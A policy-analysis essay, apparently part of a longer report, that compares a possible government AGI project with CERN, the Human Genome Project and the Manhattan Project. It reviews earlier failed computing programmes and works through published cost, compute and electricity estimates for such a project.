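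**The Human Genome Project** eventually spread its work across twenty centres in six countries, with no central machine. It set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Scientists cut the DNA into large overlapping fragments and worked out their order, and each centre then read its share. From 1996 the centres agreed to post new sequence data online within a day. Sequencing machines improved greatly during the project.

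In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that promised to sequence the human genome in three years for a tenth of the money. The public project responded by bringing its deadlines forward, and the two sides announced drafts together in June 2000. Celera had used the public project's freely available data as well as its own. The public scientists declared their work complete in April 2003, more than two years early, although about 8% of the genome was too repetitive for them to read. Other researchers filled in the rest in 2022.

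### Where an AGI project would differ

A collider is useful for decades. The LHC's tunnel was finished in the 1980s, and ATLAS expects an upgraded LHC to start there in 2030 and deliver about ten times more data than earlier runs. One of the smaller accelerators that feed it has been running since 1959. Companies that train frontier models want new chips every few years because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. An AI laboratory's buildings and power supply might last as long as a tunnel, but its members would have to keep paying for new chips. If they took nine years to agree on the laboratory and build it, as the LHC's planners hoped to do, the chips they had originally planned for would be outdated when it opened.

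CERN's approval process would also be hard to copy, because it exists to share one machine among many experiments. ATLAS and CMS use the same beam without interfering with each other, and each can check the other's findings. A training run for a frontier model occupies most of a data centre for months and produces one model. Researchers run many smaller experiments to decide how to train it, and outside groups could propose and carry out some of those. But someone has to choose what goes into the main run. If that choice went to a council of 25 governments, the members would argue over the model's design, its languages and what it should refuse to do, none of which CERN's Council has had to consider.

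CERN's duty to publish would be harder to carry over to AI. Physicists can release nearly everything from the LHC because results such as a measurement of the Higgs boson are not worth stealing. An AI laboratory could not be nearly as open, because a frontier model's weights would be a valuable target for theft. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that an international body that developed or distributed the most capable models might also spread dangerous ones, and would need to restrict the movement of weights. They cite CERN and ITER as precedents for a joint safety-research project, but for a body that would supply frontier models they cite others, including vaccine partnerships and the international nuclear fuel bank.

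CERN's ban on military work would be similarly hard to carry over to AI. Twelve governments could accept it in 1953 because the research they planned was remote from weapons, and those that wanted a bomb could pursue one elsewhere. General-purpose AI has obvious military uses. If a treaty banned military work, some members might use what their scientists had learned to run a second, secret programme.

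The last difference is competition. No company wanted to build a collider, so CERN could take its time and hire at public-sector salaries. The Human Genome Project is a better guide, since it had a private rival, Celera, and finished early. However, its scientists only had to finish the sequence once, whereas the builders of a frontier model would be behind again almost as soon as they caught up. The genome project's open data also helped Celera, and an AI project that published its methods would help its rivals in the same way.

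### Why the model might still fit

Even so, AI suits shared funding better than physics does in one respect, because a frontier model is extremely expensive to train but its finished weights cost almost nothing to copy. Ten governments that each trained their own model would pay for much the same work ten times. If they trained one together, all ten could use it at once, although each would still need chips to run it. Physicists, by contrast, have to divide up the time on a single collider.

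Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the European research confederation CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), make the fullest case for copying CERN itself. They attribute CERN's success to six features: a treaty, independence from companies and individual governments, a council of scientific and political delegates, stable long-term funding, a single site, and visiting scientists who take their knowledge home. They complain that the European Commission uses the CERN name for AI data centres and research grants that have almost none of these features.

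CERN's treaty only partly explains its independence. The treaty obliges members to pay their share of whatever budget the Council adopts, but it does not fix the budget. CERN learned this in 1996, when Germany wanted to save money. Nor does the treaty require one of each country's two delegates to be a scientist. CERN's independence therefore also depends a good deal on habit and on trust between people who have worked together for years, which a new AI body would not have at the start.

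An international staff would be an attraction. Europe has plenty of good AI researchers, but Hoos and Irgens point out that many of them work for American companies. A well-equipped laboratory that belonged to no single country might bring some back, especially those who would rather not work for a foreign company or their own defence ministry. But the staff rotation that Hoos and Irgens admire could also spread secrets. CERN's founders intended physicists to take home everything they learned, whereas the members of an AI project would have to consider which countries could gain a frontier laboratory's training methods when researchers went home.

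Legitimacy is the part of the CERN model that would best survive these changes. A frontier model owned jointly by 25 governments is easier for the rest of the world to accept than one owned by a single government or company, particularly if no member can give the staff orders. The project could gain this legitimacy without publishing the weights or keeping the chips for thirty years, but its members would have to accept decisions they voted against. Countries are more likely to do that for particle physics than for a technology they think may decide wars.

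Some programmes combine features of shared facilities and moonshots. The Super Collider was intended for physics research, but it relied on a national government for funding, as a moonshot does, and was cancelled when that government lost patience. The Human Genome Project had a clear goal, like a moonshot, but its work was spread over several countries. An AGI project run by several states would also be a mixture. It would have a defined goal and probably a great deal of secrecy, but decisions would go through a council.

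| | Moonshot-style programme | Collider-style programme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One defined result, usually by a deadline | A facility that serves many experiments |
| Funder | One government | Many states, in agreed shares |
| Decision rule | One agency or director decides, and the government controls the budget | Member states vote or seek consensus, and large contributors may have extra weight |
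| Duration | Years, until the project reaches its goal | Decades, with upgrades |
| Openness | Varies: the Manhattan Project was secret, Apollo largely public | Scientists publish their results |
| Way of failing | It misses the goal, or the government stops paying | Costs and delays grow while members find it hard to agree on changes or leave |

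## Is AGI understood well enough for a large budget to speed it up?

Large budgets for moonshots and colliders pay for things that engineers already know roughly how to build. Nobody has built AGI, and researchers disagree about whether today's methods will lead to it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, proposed tests for judging when a Manhattan Project could build AGI. The paper came out in the same year as GPT-3, an early large language model, but its tests are still useful.

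### Surface area and the runway

If the US government had decided in 1932 to spend 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Levin and Maas use this example to show that willingness to spend is not enough. Physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932 and fission at the end of 1938, so an official with unlimited money would not have known what to spend it on. Once physicists understood fission, they could split the work into problems such as enriching uranium, working the metals and shaping the explosives, and Groves could give each to a different team.

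Levin and Maas call this divisibility the "surface area" of a problem. A problem with a small surface area requires insights that each depend on the one before, so thousands of extra researchers can do little to speed up the work. When the surface area is large, many teams can work on different parts at once, and more funding speeds up progress. The "runway" is the period when the path to AGI is clear enough for a massive budget to greatly reduce the time needed to reach it. A state could then "sprint" by spending ten to a hundred times more than existing projects, and might finish in three and a half to eight years instead of a decade or more.

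They saw three possibilities. AI might be approaching the runway, with some basic discoveries still to come. It might already be on the runway, if larger versions of existing models would be enough to reach AGI. Or there might never be a runway, because AGI would arrive suddenly after one cheap discovery that let existing computers do far more.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AI was still approaching the point where a large budget could speed up AGI. Almost no leading researcher claimed to have a full plan for AGI, and no government seemed to have started a crash project to build it. No AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid for more. Levin and Maas reasoned that if anyone had a convincing plan, somebody would have funded it.

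One reason given for doubting that AGI would arrive without a long lead-up is that the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence, because those projects are famous for their engineering. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, on which the Manhattan Project depended, with equipment that fitted on a table.

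### The signs in late 2026

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that a field has reached the runway. The one that has changed the most is the behaviour of people with inside knowledge. In 2019, Microsoft's multi-year investment of $1 billion in OpenAI stood out. The largest technology companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this is evidence that the companies have found ways to use the money. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a company might spend as much just to sell better chatbots and coding tools.

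Another sign is that progress depends more on things money can buy, such as chips, than on rare talent. This is now clearly true of AI. Levin and Maas put the cost of GPT-3's computation at about $12 million. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took roughly 1,600 times as many operations as training GPT-3.

They also wanted a "production function", a formula for how much performance improves with more compute, data and training time. Developers have only part of one, because they can forecast text-prediction errors but cannot work out from those forecasts how large a training run AGI would take.

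The roadmap is the least convincing part. It should list smaller problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. Developers can name weaknesses in today's models, such as unreliability on long tasks and trouble learning from a few examples on the job, but nobody has shown that fixing these would be enough. People who define AGI differently would also write different lists.

The remaining two signs are parallel approaches and fast feedback. Several companies train competing models, and each runs many small experiments at once. But most of them use closely related methods, so a shared flaw would delay them all. Feedback is fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program almost immediately. It is much slower when a model has to control a robot or carry out a project that lasts weeks.

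Money buys better models, but it is uncertain whether it can buy AGI. The growth of private spending also changes what a state could add. Levin and Maas calculated that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would come to about $80 billion a year, far more than any AI laboratory was spending in 2020. Companies together now spend more than that, so a government that matched the Manhattan Project's share would be adding to an intensive effort already under way.

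### Three programmes that began too early

Governments have misjudged before whether a technology was understood well enough for a large budget to speed it up. Levin and Maas mention one case, the US Strategic Computing Initiative, and Japan and the European Union have paid for similar mistakes. Levin and Maas argue that even if nine out of ten such projects are premature, the tenth would still matter.

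| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | Japan's trade ministry | US Defense Department | European Union |
| Years | 1982–1993 | 1983–1993 | 2013–2023 |
| Budget | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | about $1 billion | €607 million |
| Main ambition | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Machines that see, hear, speak and think | A computer simulation of the human brain |

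**The Fifth Generation project** began with three years of planning and well over a hundred committee meetings, according to a participant's account in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). The committee chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. It wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could draw at least 100 million logical conclusions a second. The trade ministry and private companies set up a central institute, which had a staff of around 100 young engineers according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

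The institute built parallel computers, an operating system and new programming languages. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised its "enormous gains" from running many processors at once. But the New York Times reported that month that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). According to the article, the industry had moved in another direction while the project kept to its plan. Much of the software ran only on the project's own special machines, and a two-year follow-on project had to adapt it to ordinary ones.

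Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project on the grounds that it was meant to do basic research for the whole world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. That answers the complaint about sales. But the ministry had also committed for a decade to one theory of how machines could reason, and today's leading models learn from data instead of relying on rules that programmers write.

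**The Strategic Computing Initiative** was partly a response to the Japanese project. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid universities and companies to develop better chips, faster computers and AI software at the same time, with each layer meant to support the one above. The agency also chose three military applications: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy (*Computer technology*, Issues in Science and Technology).

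Some parts of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme worked very well. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, found that the research on speech and language met or exceeded its goals. By late 1989 one system could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy. A planning program helped move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990, and DARPA's money helped make parallel computers practical. But the agency cancelled the robotic vehicle and the pilot's associate. Computer vision could not produce a consistent picture of the world, and engineers had to build a separate expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, for each job.

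Management was part of Strategic Computing's trouble. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, and the three people who had set up the programme all left within months of each other in 1985. But Roland and Shiman think the deeper problem was that the components did not exist yet. Apollo's managers could plan how to fit components together because they already had them or knew how to make them, whereas Strategic Computing's researchers had to invent theirs, and "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance".

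Faster computers did not fix the software's problems, but this may be because they were still far too slow. DARPA's planners imagined a thinking machine that would run ten billion instructions a second, and a single modern AI chip can perform about a hundred thousand times as many operations. The software's failure therefore may not count against the hope that more compute will produce AGI, though no budget in 1983 could have bought today's chips.

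**The Human Brain Project** tried to understand intelligence by simulating the brain. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would simulate a human brain down to its cells within ten years. The European Union and its partners promised €1 billion. The project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) counts more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries.

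The researchers revolted in the project's first year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the work on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and a network of 18 laboratories left. That July, scientists sent the European Commission an open letter criticising the project's management and scientific direction. The letter had more than 150 signatures according to Scientific American, and several hundred according to *Human Brain Project*, an assessment for the Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024). The signatories wanted an independent review and an outside steering committee.

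A 27-member mediation committee told the project to choose fewer, more achievable goals, bring back cognitive neuroscience and open part of its budget to outsiders. In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three-person executive with a larger group. Markram later said some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". But his critics also doubted the vision itself. He treated the brain as an engineering problem, while many of them thought the science needed for that was still missing.

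The project never simulated a whole human brain. It did produce a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions, a shared research platform called EBRAINS and computer models of individual patients' brains. French hospitals have tested these models in a 356-patient trial of epilepsy surgery. Pipa and colleagues judged the project a success and reported that it had beaten nine of its 15 performance targets. Several of those targets counted how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it, which is a poor measure of progress towards a simulated brain. An AGI project could likewise meet its milestones without getting closer to AGI.

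Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, told Scientific American that it might not have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". DARPA's director similarly insisted on the three military applications because he thought Congress would not pay for a general research programme. Officials considering an AGI project should therefore expect some applicants to overstate how well the route to AGI is understood.

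### More compute or new ideas?

People who think a large budget could already speed up AGI can point to how far language models have come since 2020. In October 2026, OpenAI posted papers by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The same month, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, a kind of proof that used to take experts years.

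These results matter for the argument about surface area because Levin and Maas assumed that money could buy chips but not insights. If models can do a growing share of AI research, spending on compute can also produce some insights, and a missing idea is less of an obstacle. How much AI already speeds up AI research is uncertain, so this is a reason for optimism but not yet enough to base a plan on.

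The best-known opponent of this view is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. His main example, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), is that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

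LeCun accepts that language models are very good at mathematics and programming, but he attributes this to the predictable sequences in those subjects and says most information about the real world is much harder to predict. The recent mathematics results do not refute this view, though "predictable" seems an odd word for a solution that nobody had found before. The models' success may owe more to the fact that computers can check proofs and programs, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Researchers do not yet know how well skills learned that way carry over to work that computers cannot check.

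The two sides also differ over what they are trying to build. AGI is usually defined by cognitive work, so a model that could do almost all office work might count even if it could not drive a car, but it would not satisfy LeCun. His own approach is also unproven. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in May supported the theory behind it but found that current models were still brittle.

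### Concentrate the money or spread it?

If more compute is enough to reach AGI, a central project should put most of its money into a few very large training runs. If AGI needs a new architecture, the project should pay many groups to try different ideas instead of choosing a winner early, as Japan's committee did.

Groves also paid for several methods at once, but his physicists had good reason to think that each could produce fuel. Nobody can offer a similar assurance about new AI architectures, so most of those funded would probably fail. Roland and Shiman conclude that basic research should aim for a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. The Human Brain Project shows that research can be too broad. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, complained that it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer, and its results were fragmented.

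Testing a new idea is cheap compared with a frontier training run. AMI Labs, for example, is working with $1.03 billion. An American AGI project funded at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would have about $120 billion in its most expensive year. A tenth of that would pay for eleven laboratories of AMI's size. A government could therefore back the largest training runs and still fund a serious search for alternatives.

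Stephen Squires, who managed computer research at DARPA, had a rule that would suit such a search. He readily gave small sums to promising ideas, but gave larger sums only to projects that had shown they could grow. A government could not build its data centres this way, because it would have to order chips and electricity long before it knew which ideas would work. But most AI chips can train many kinds of model, so if the project chose the wrong architecture, it would probably waste less of its hardware than the Fifth Generation project did.

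## What would the project cost, and how long would it take?

Published estimates for a public AI project range from about €10 billion to $244 billion a year. The estimates cover different projects, and none gives the cost of AGI itself, because nobody knows how large a training run it would take. Each is based either on the cost of chips, buildings, electricity and staff, or on the share of GDP spent on an earlier programme.

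### Four estimates

Levin and Maas use a figure of $80 billion a year, which is equivalent to the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo reached at their peaks. They allowed three and a half to eight years for a sprint, so the total would be $280–640 billion. This is probably too high for a project that copied either programme, since both spent at their peak rate only briefly.

In *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the European research associations CLAIRE and euRobotics asked governments for roughly €100 billion between 2024 and 2029. They did not itemise the sum, but said that the yearly amount would be about 10% of the EU budget, 12 times CERN's budget and 73% of NASA's. Their goal was less ambitious than AGI. The money would pay for trustworthy European alternatives to systems like ChatGPT, including systems that control robots.

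The Centre for Future Generations estimated in 2024 that a European laboratory would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. At about €65,000 each, they would cost €13 billion. The Centre added €5 billion to connect them and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and on-site power equipment. A staff of 3,000, paid an average of €500,000 a year, would cost €4.5 billion over three years. Electricity would cost €1.5 billion and other running costs would be €1 billion, for a total of €31.5 billion. The Centre rounded this up to €35 billion in its press release, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024). The electricity figure looks too high, since the Centre's own assumptions about price and use give about €0.9 billion.

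In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) instead started with a fixed budget and calculated the largest training run it could buy by the end of 2027. They assumed $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of US GDP. NASA's total spending peaked at the same share of GDP, about twice the peak share for Apollo alone.

| | Cost per year | Total | What the money would buy |
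|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and Maas | $80 billion | $280–640 billion over 3.5–8 years | A sprint to AGI |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics | €16.7 billion | €100 billion over 6 years | European alternatives to today's generative AI |
| Centre for Future Generations | €10.5 billion | €31.5 billion over 3 years | 200,000 superchips and a laboratory of 3,000 people |
| Berg and Ho | $244 billion | $732 billion over 3 years | One training run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's |

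The Centre's plan is cheap by the standards of defence spending. Levin and Maas cite a projected cost of about $16 billion a year over 60 years for the F-35 fighter jet.

### Epoch's calculation, line by line

Berg and Ho started from the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. It performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for every dollar it costs, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would cost about $45,000. They assumed that a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, so a dollar spent in the third year would buy 1.69 times as much as one spent in the first.

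| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion |
| Keep 80% for hardware | $195 billion a year |
| Add up three years (1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99) | Equivalent to $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Multiply by 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Double the speed by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 3.4 × 10²² operations a second |
| Assume the chips achieve 40% of their top speed | 1.4 × 10²² operations a second |
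| Run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

The project would save up three years' worth of chips and then use them all on one run, so the run depends on $732 billion of spending. The estimated size of the run also assumes that developers can use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but which chips process twice as fast. If the developers had to use 16-bit numbers throughout, the run would shrink to 6 × 10²⁸ operations.

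Berg and Ho checked the result with a second method. They projected Nvidia's sales, took the American share and assumed that the government would gather most of those chips into one project. This came to about $230 billion of hardware a year and the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they say could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. They do not show how they calculated the number of operations, and it is hard to reproduce. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, as in their other calculation, 27 million H100s would perform only 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in that time.

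Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ operations, between the other two. They describe it as about 500 times the size of the training run for Grok 3, then the largest known, and 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. With 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, the multiples would be about 300 and 5,700. A factor of two or so hardly matters in a forecast this rough, and all three figures are far larger than any run that existed in 2025.

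### How much electricity would it need?

The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, according to Berg and Ho. That is more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. Their assumptions allow a rough reconstruction:

1. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so 27 million chips would draw 34.4 gigawatts.
2. Cooling and other overheads add 10%, which brings the total to 37.9 gigawatts.
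3. Multiplying by 40% utilisation gives 15.1 gigawatts.
4. Newer chips do the same work with less energy, improving by 40% a year. If the average chip is about two years newer than the H100, this halves the total to roughly 7.4 gigawatts.

The third step is doubtful. In the earlier calculation, 40% was the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in training. A chip still draws a lot of power while it waits for data, as do its memory and network connections, so consumption would probably not fall to 40% of the maximum. The Centre for Future Generations assumes 80% when it estimates electricity costs. At 80%, Berg and Ho's cluster would need 14.8 gigawatts, and at full power 18.5.

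This changes their conclusion about power. They argue that the project could run on the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that the United States expected to install in 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but not 14.8. Their alternative is to enlarge a site already under development in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and take the extra power from nearby plants. Beyond what developers already planned, the Pennsylvania site would need about 6% of the state's generating capacity at 7.4 gigawatts and about 21% at 14.8 gigawatts, enough for residents and businesses to notice.

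The largest data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at a little under one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's ranking. The project would need a site about eight times as large on Berg and Ho's assumptions, or sixteen times with the higher power figure. Berg and Ho assumed a single site because it is the hardest case. Spreading the run over several sites would ease the power problem, but the chips would have to exchange data over long distances.

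### Would the project still be ahead?

Epoch's headline training run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's did in 2025. An earlier Epoch report examined fourfold annual growth in training compute. If the largest private runs have grown at that pace since Grok 4, they would now use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would reach 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. A public project that met Berg and Ho's target would then be almost two years ahead of private runs, which agrees with their estimate.

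But that schedule required spending to start in 2025, and no government has begun to spend on that scale. If a project started in January 2027 with the same yearly budget, it would finish buying chips at the end of 2029. Because chips would have improved, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. At fourfold growth, private companies would have reached 2.4 × 10²⁹ by then, so the public project would not be ahead.

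Private training runs may well grow more slowly. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, that would increase their computing power about 2.4-fold a year. If training runs grew only that fast, the largest private run at the end of 2029 would use around 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the public project would be about two and a half years ahead. The value of an Apollo-size budget therefore depends heavily on how long the private boom lasts.

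### What companies already spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four companies' forecasts of their capital spending for 2026. Amazon expects about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, or about 2.4% of US GDP.

The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would now be about $122 billion a year, a sixth of what these four companies spend. NASA's peak share would be $244 billion, or a third. Some of the private money goes abroad, and some has nothing to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. But even if only half of the four companies' total went to AI in the United States, that would be $365 billion, well above NASA's peak share. With $244 billion, the government would be the largest single investor,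 slightly ahead of Amazon.

Chip sales lead to a similar conclusion. NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the three months to 25 October 2026. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion that quarter to about $130 billion in the next. At that quarter's rate, its data-centre sales would be $430 billion a year. Berg and Ho's project would spend almost half that amount, $195 billion a year, on hardware. The Centre for Future Generations' €13 billion for superchips equals about two weeks of NVIDIA's data-centre sales.

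Companies have also promised to spend much more. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had commitments of $895 billion. An amended filing a week later raised them to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Half of that is due before the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion within twelve months. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has $924 billion of purchase commitments. Adding these sums together may count some of the same chips twice, because AI developers rent data centres from the big technology companies.

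In 2020, Levin and Maas defined a sprint as a project ten to a hundred times the size of existing ones, which they thought was effectively beyond the means of the private sector. Ten times Anthropic's bill for the coming year would be $707 billion, or 2.3% of US GDP, and a hundred times would be almost a quarter of GDP. By that definition, $80 billion or even $244 billion would no longer pay for a sprint.

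Private spending could also collapse. Over the past twelve months, the four technology companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and its obligations for the coming year are slightly more than four times that. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results. If investors lost patience, a government could keep frontier research going and would probably find chips and engineers much cheaper. The case for spending public money then is better than the case for trying to outspend the companies while they are growing.

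### What a government could add

A government could combine computing power that is now split among companies. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American AI chips would let the largest project use four to five times as much compute, even without new power stations. With compute growing fourfold a year, that increase equals about one year of progress.

Companies already use the pooled chips for other work, including answering customers' requests. If the government took all of Anthropic's chips for a 100-day run, the company would lose more than $18 billion in revenue at its current rate. None of the four estimates includes compensation for such losses. A government could take only part of each company's capacity, but the run would then be smaller.

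The project could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government require suppliers to fill its orders first. Officials used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Groves had a similar priority rating for the Manhattan Project. Priority orders would help the project get turbines, transformers and chips sooner, but until factories expanded, other buyers would wait longer and the country's total computing power would hardly change.

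A government can increase the total power supply by approving power plants and lines faster, though Berg and Ho do not estimate how much time this would save. It could also grant faster permits to private companies without running an AGI project, so this benefit is a weak argument for such a project.

The project might also pay less for chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its products cost about a quarter of their sale price to make and deliver. In the Manhattan Project, DuPont charged its costs plus one dollar. A government that got similar terms from Nvidia could in theory buy four times as many chips for the same money, if factories could make them. But DuPont accepted those terms in wartime, for a product with no other buyers, and Nvidia's shareholders would have little reason to do the same.

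### Why money cannot buy all the time

According to Berg and Ho, the generating equipment for 7.4 gigawatts might cost about $8 billion, or about 1% of their project's total budget. Time is the harder constraint, since an earlier Epoch report found that power plants larger than three gigawatts usually take around five years to build. Berg and Ho think government backing could shorten this a lot, and cite a large gas-power programme in Egypt as proof. A government could also requisition existing plants, which would be quicker still but would take electricity from other users.

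Data centres take much less time to build than the power supply they need. Berg and Ho say that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, and that even 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. A project could therefore end up with buildings full of chips and no electricity to run them. In a related case, Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

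Chips would also take time to obtain. Nvidia's own supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. A government that wanted half of Nvidia's output would have to displace customers whose plans depend on those chips. Berg and Ho also warn that a national project might start during a war, for example over Taiwan, which would make it harder for Nvidia to supply all the chips.

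The chips become outdated quickly. Alphabet assumes its servers and networking equipment will be useful for about six years, and its data centres for seven to 40. Berg and Ho spread the cost of chips over four years. At the rates of improvement they use, a chip bought four years from now would do almost three times as much work per dollar as one bought today, and almost four times as much per unit of energy. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would have about €18 billion of chips and connections. Replacing them every four to six years to keep the laboratory near the frontier would cost €3–4.5 billion a year.

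Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. Developers normally test a new method in small runs, then in larger ones, because new problems appear at larger scales. If each step were ten times larger than the last, getting from Grok 4's size to 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take three steps. The smaller runs need not take long, since a cluster that can do the final run in 100 days could in principle do one a tenth as large in ten days. People need much longer to find out what went wrong and decide what to change. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

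A project could get all its chips and electricity on schedule and still spend a year or more learning to use them. More money would help with this only if the extra staff could work on separate problems.

### How large an overrun should planners expect?

Planners usually estimate a project's cost by listing its parts and adding up their prices, as the Centre for Future Generations did. In reference-class forecasting, planners instead find out how far similar finished projects exceeded their budgets and adjust the new estimate accordingly. The method grew out of work by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and several governments have used it, including those of the United Kingdom, Denmark and Hong Kong.

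Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published the best-known data on cost overruns in 2002, from 258 transport projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) gives their average overruns, after inflation, as 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), Flyvbjerg reports that nine out of ten projects cost more than planned and that he found overruns in all 20 countries he covered. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found a lower average overrun in the Netherlands, 16.5%, and about a third of the projects there finished on budget or up to 20% below it.

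Applied to the €35 billion figure, these averages give:

| Reference class | Number of projects | Average overrun | Adjusted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 58 | 45% | €51 billion |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | €47 billion |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | €42 billion |
| Dutch transport projects | 78 | 16.5% | €41 billion |

A project that budgets for only the average overrun still has a large chance of needing more. The Dutch overruns had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Assuming a normal distribution, which is only roughly right, a government that wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would have to add 50% to its estimate. That would raise the €35 billion to about €53 billion, even in the mildest of the four classes. Flyvbjerg makes this kind of adjustment for British railways in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), adding more when the funder will accept less risk.

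It is far from clear that an AI laboratory belongs in any of these classes. More than half of the Centre's budget would go on chips and the equipment that connects them, which a supplier sells at an agreed price. Only €6.5 billion is for construction. If construction overran by the same proportion as a railway, it would add €2.9 billion to the itemised total of €31.5 billion. The Centre rounds that total up to €35 billion, which would be just enough to cover the overrun.

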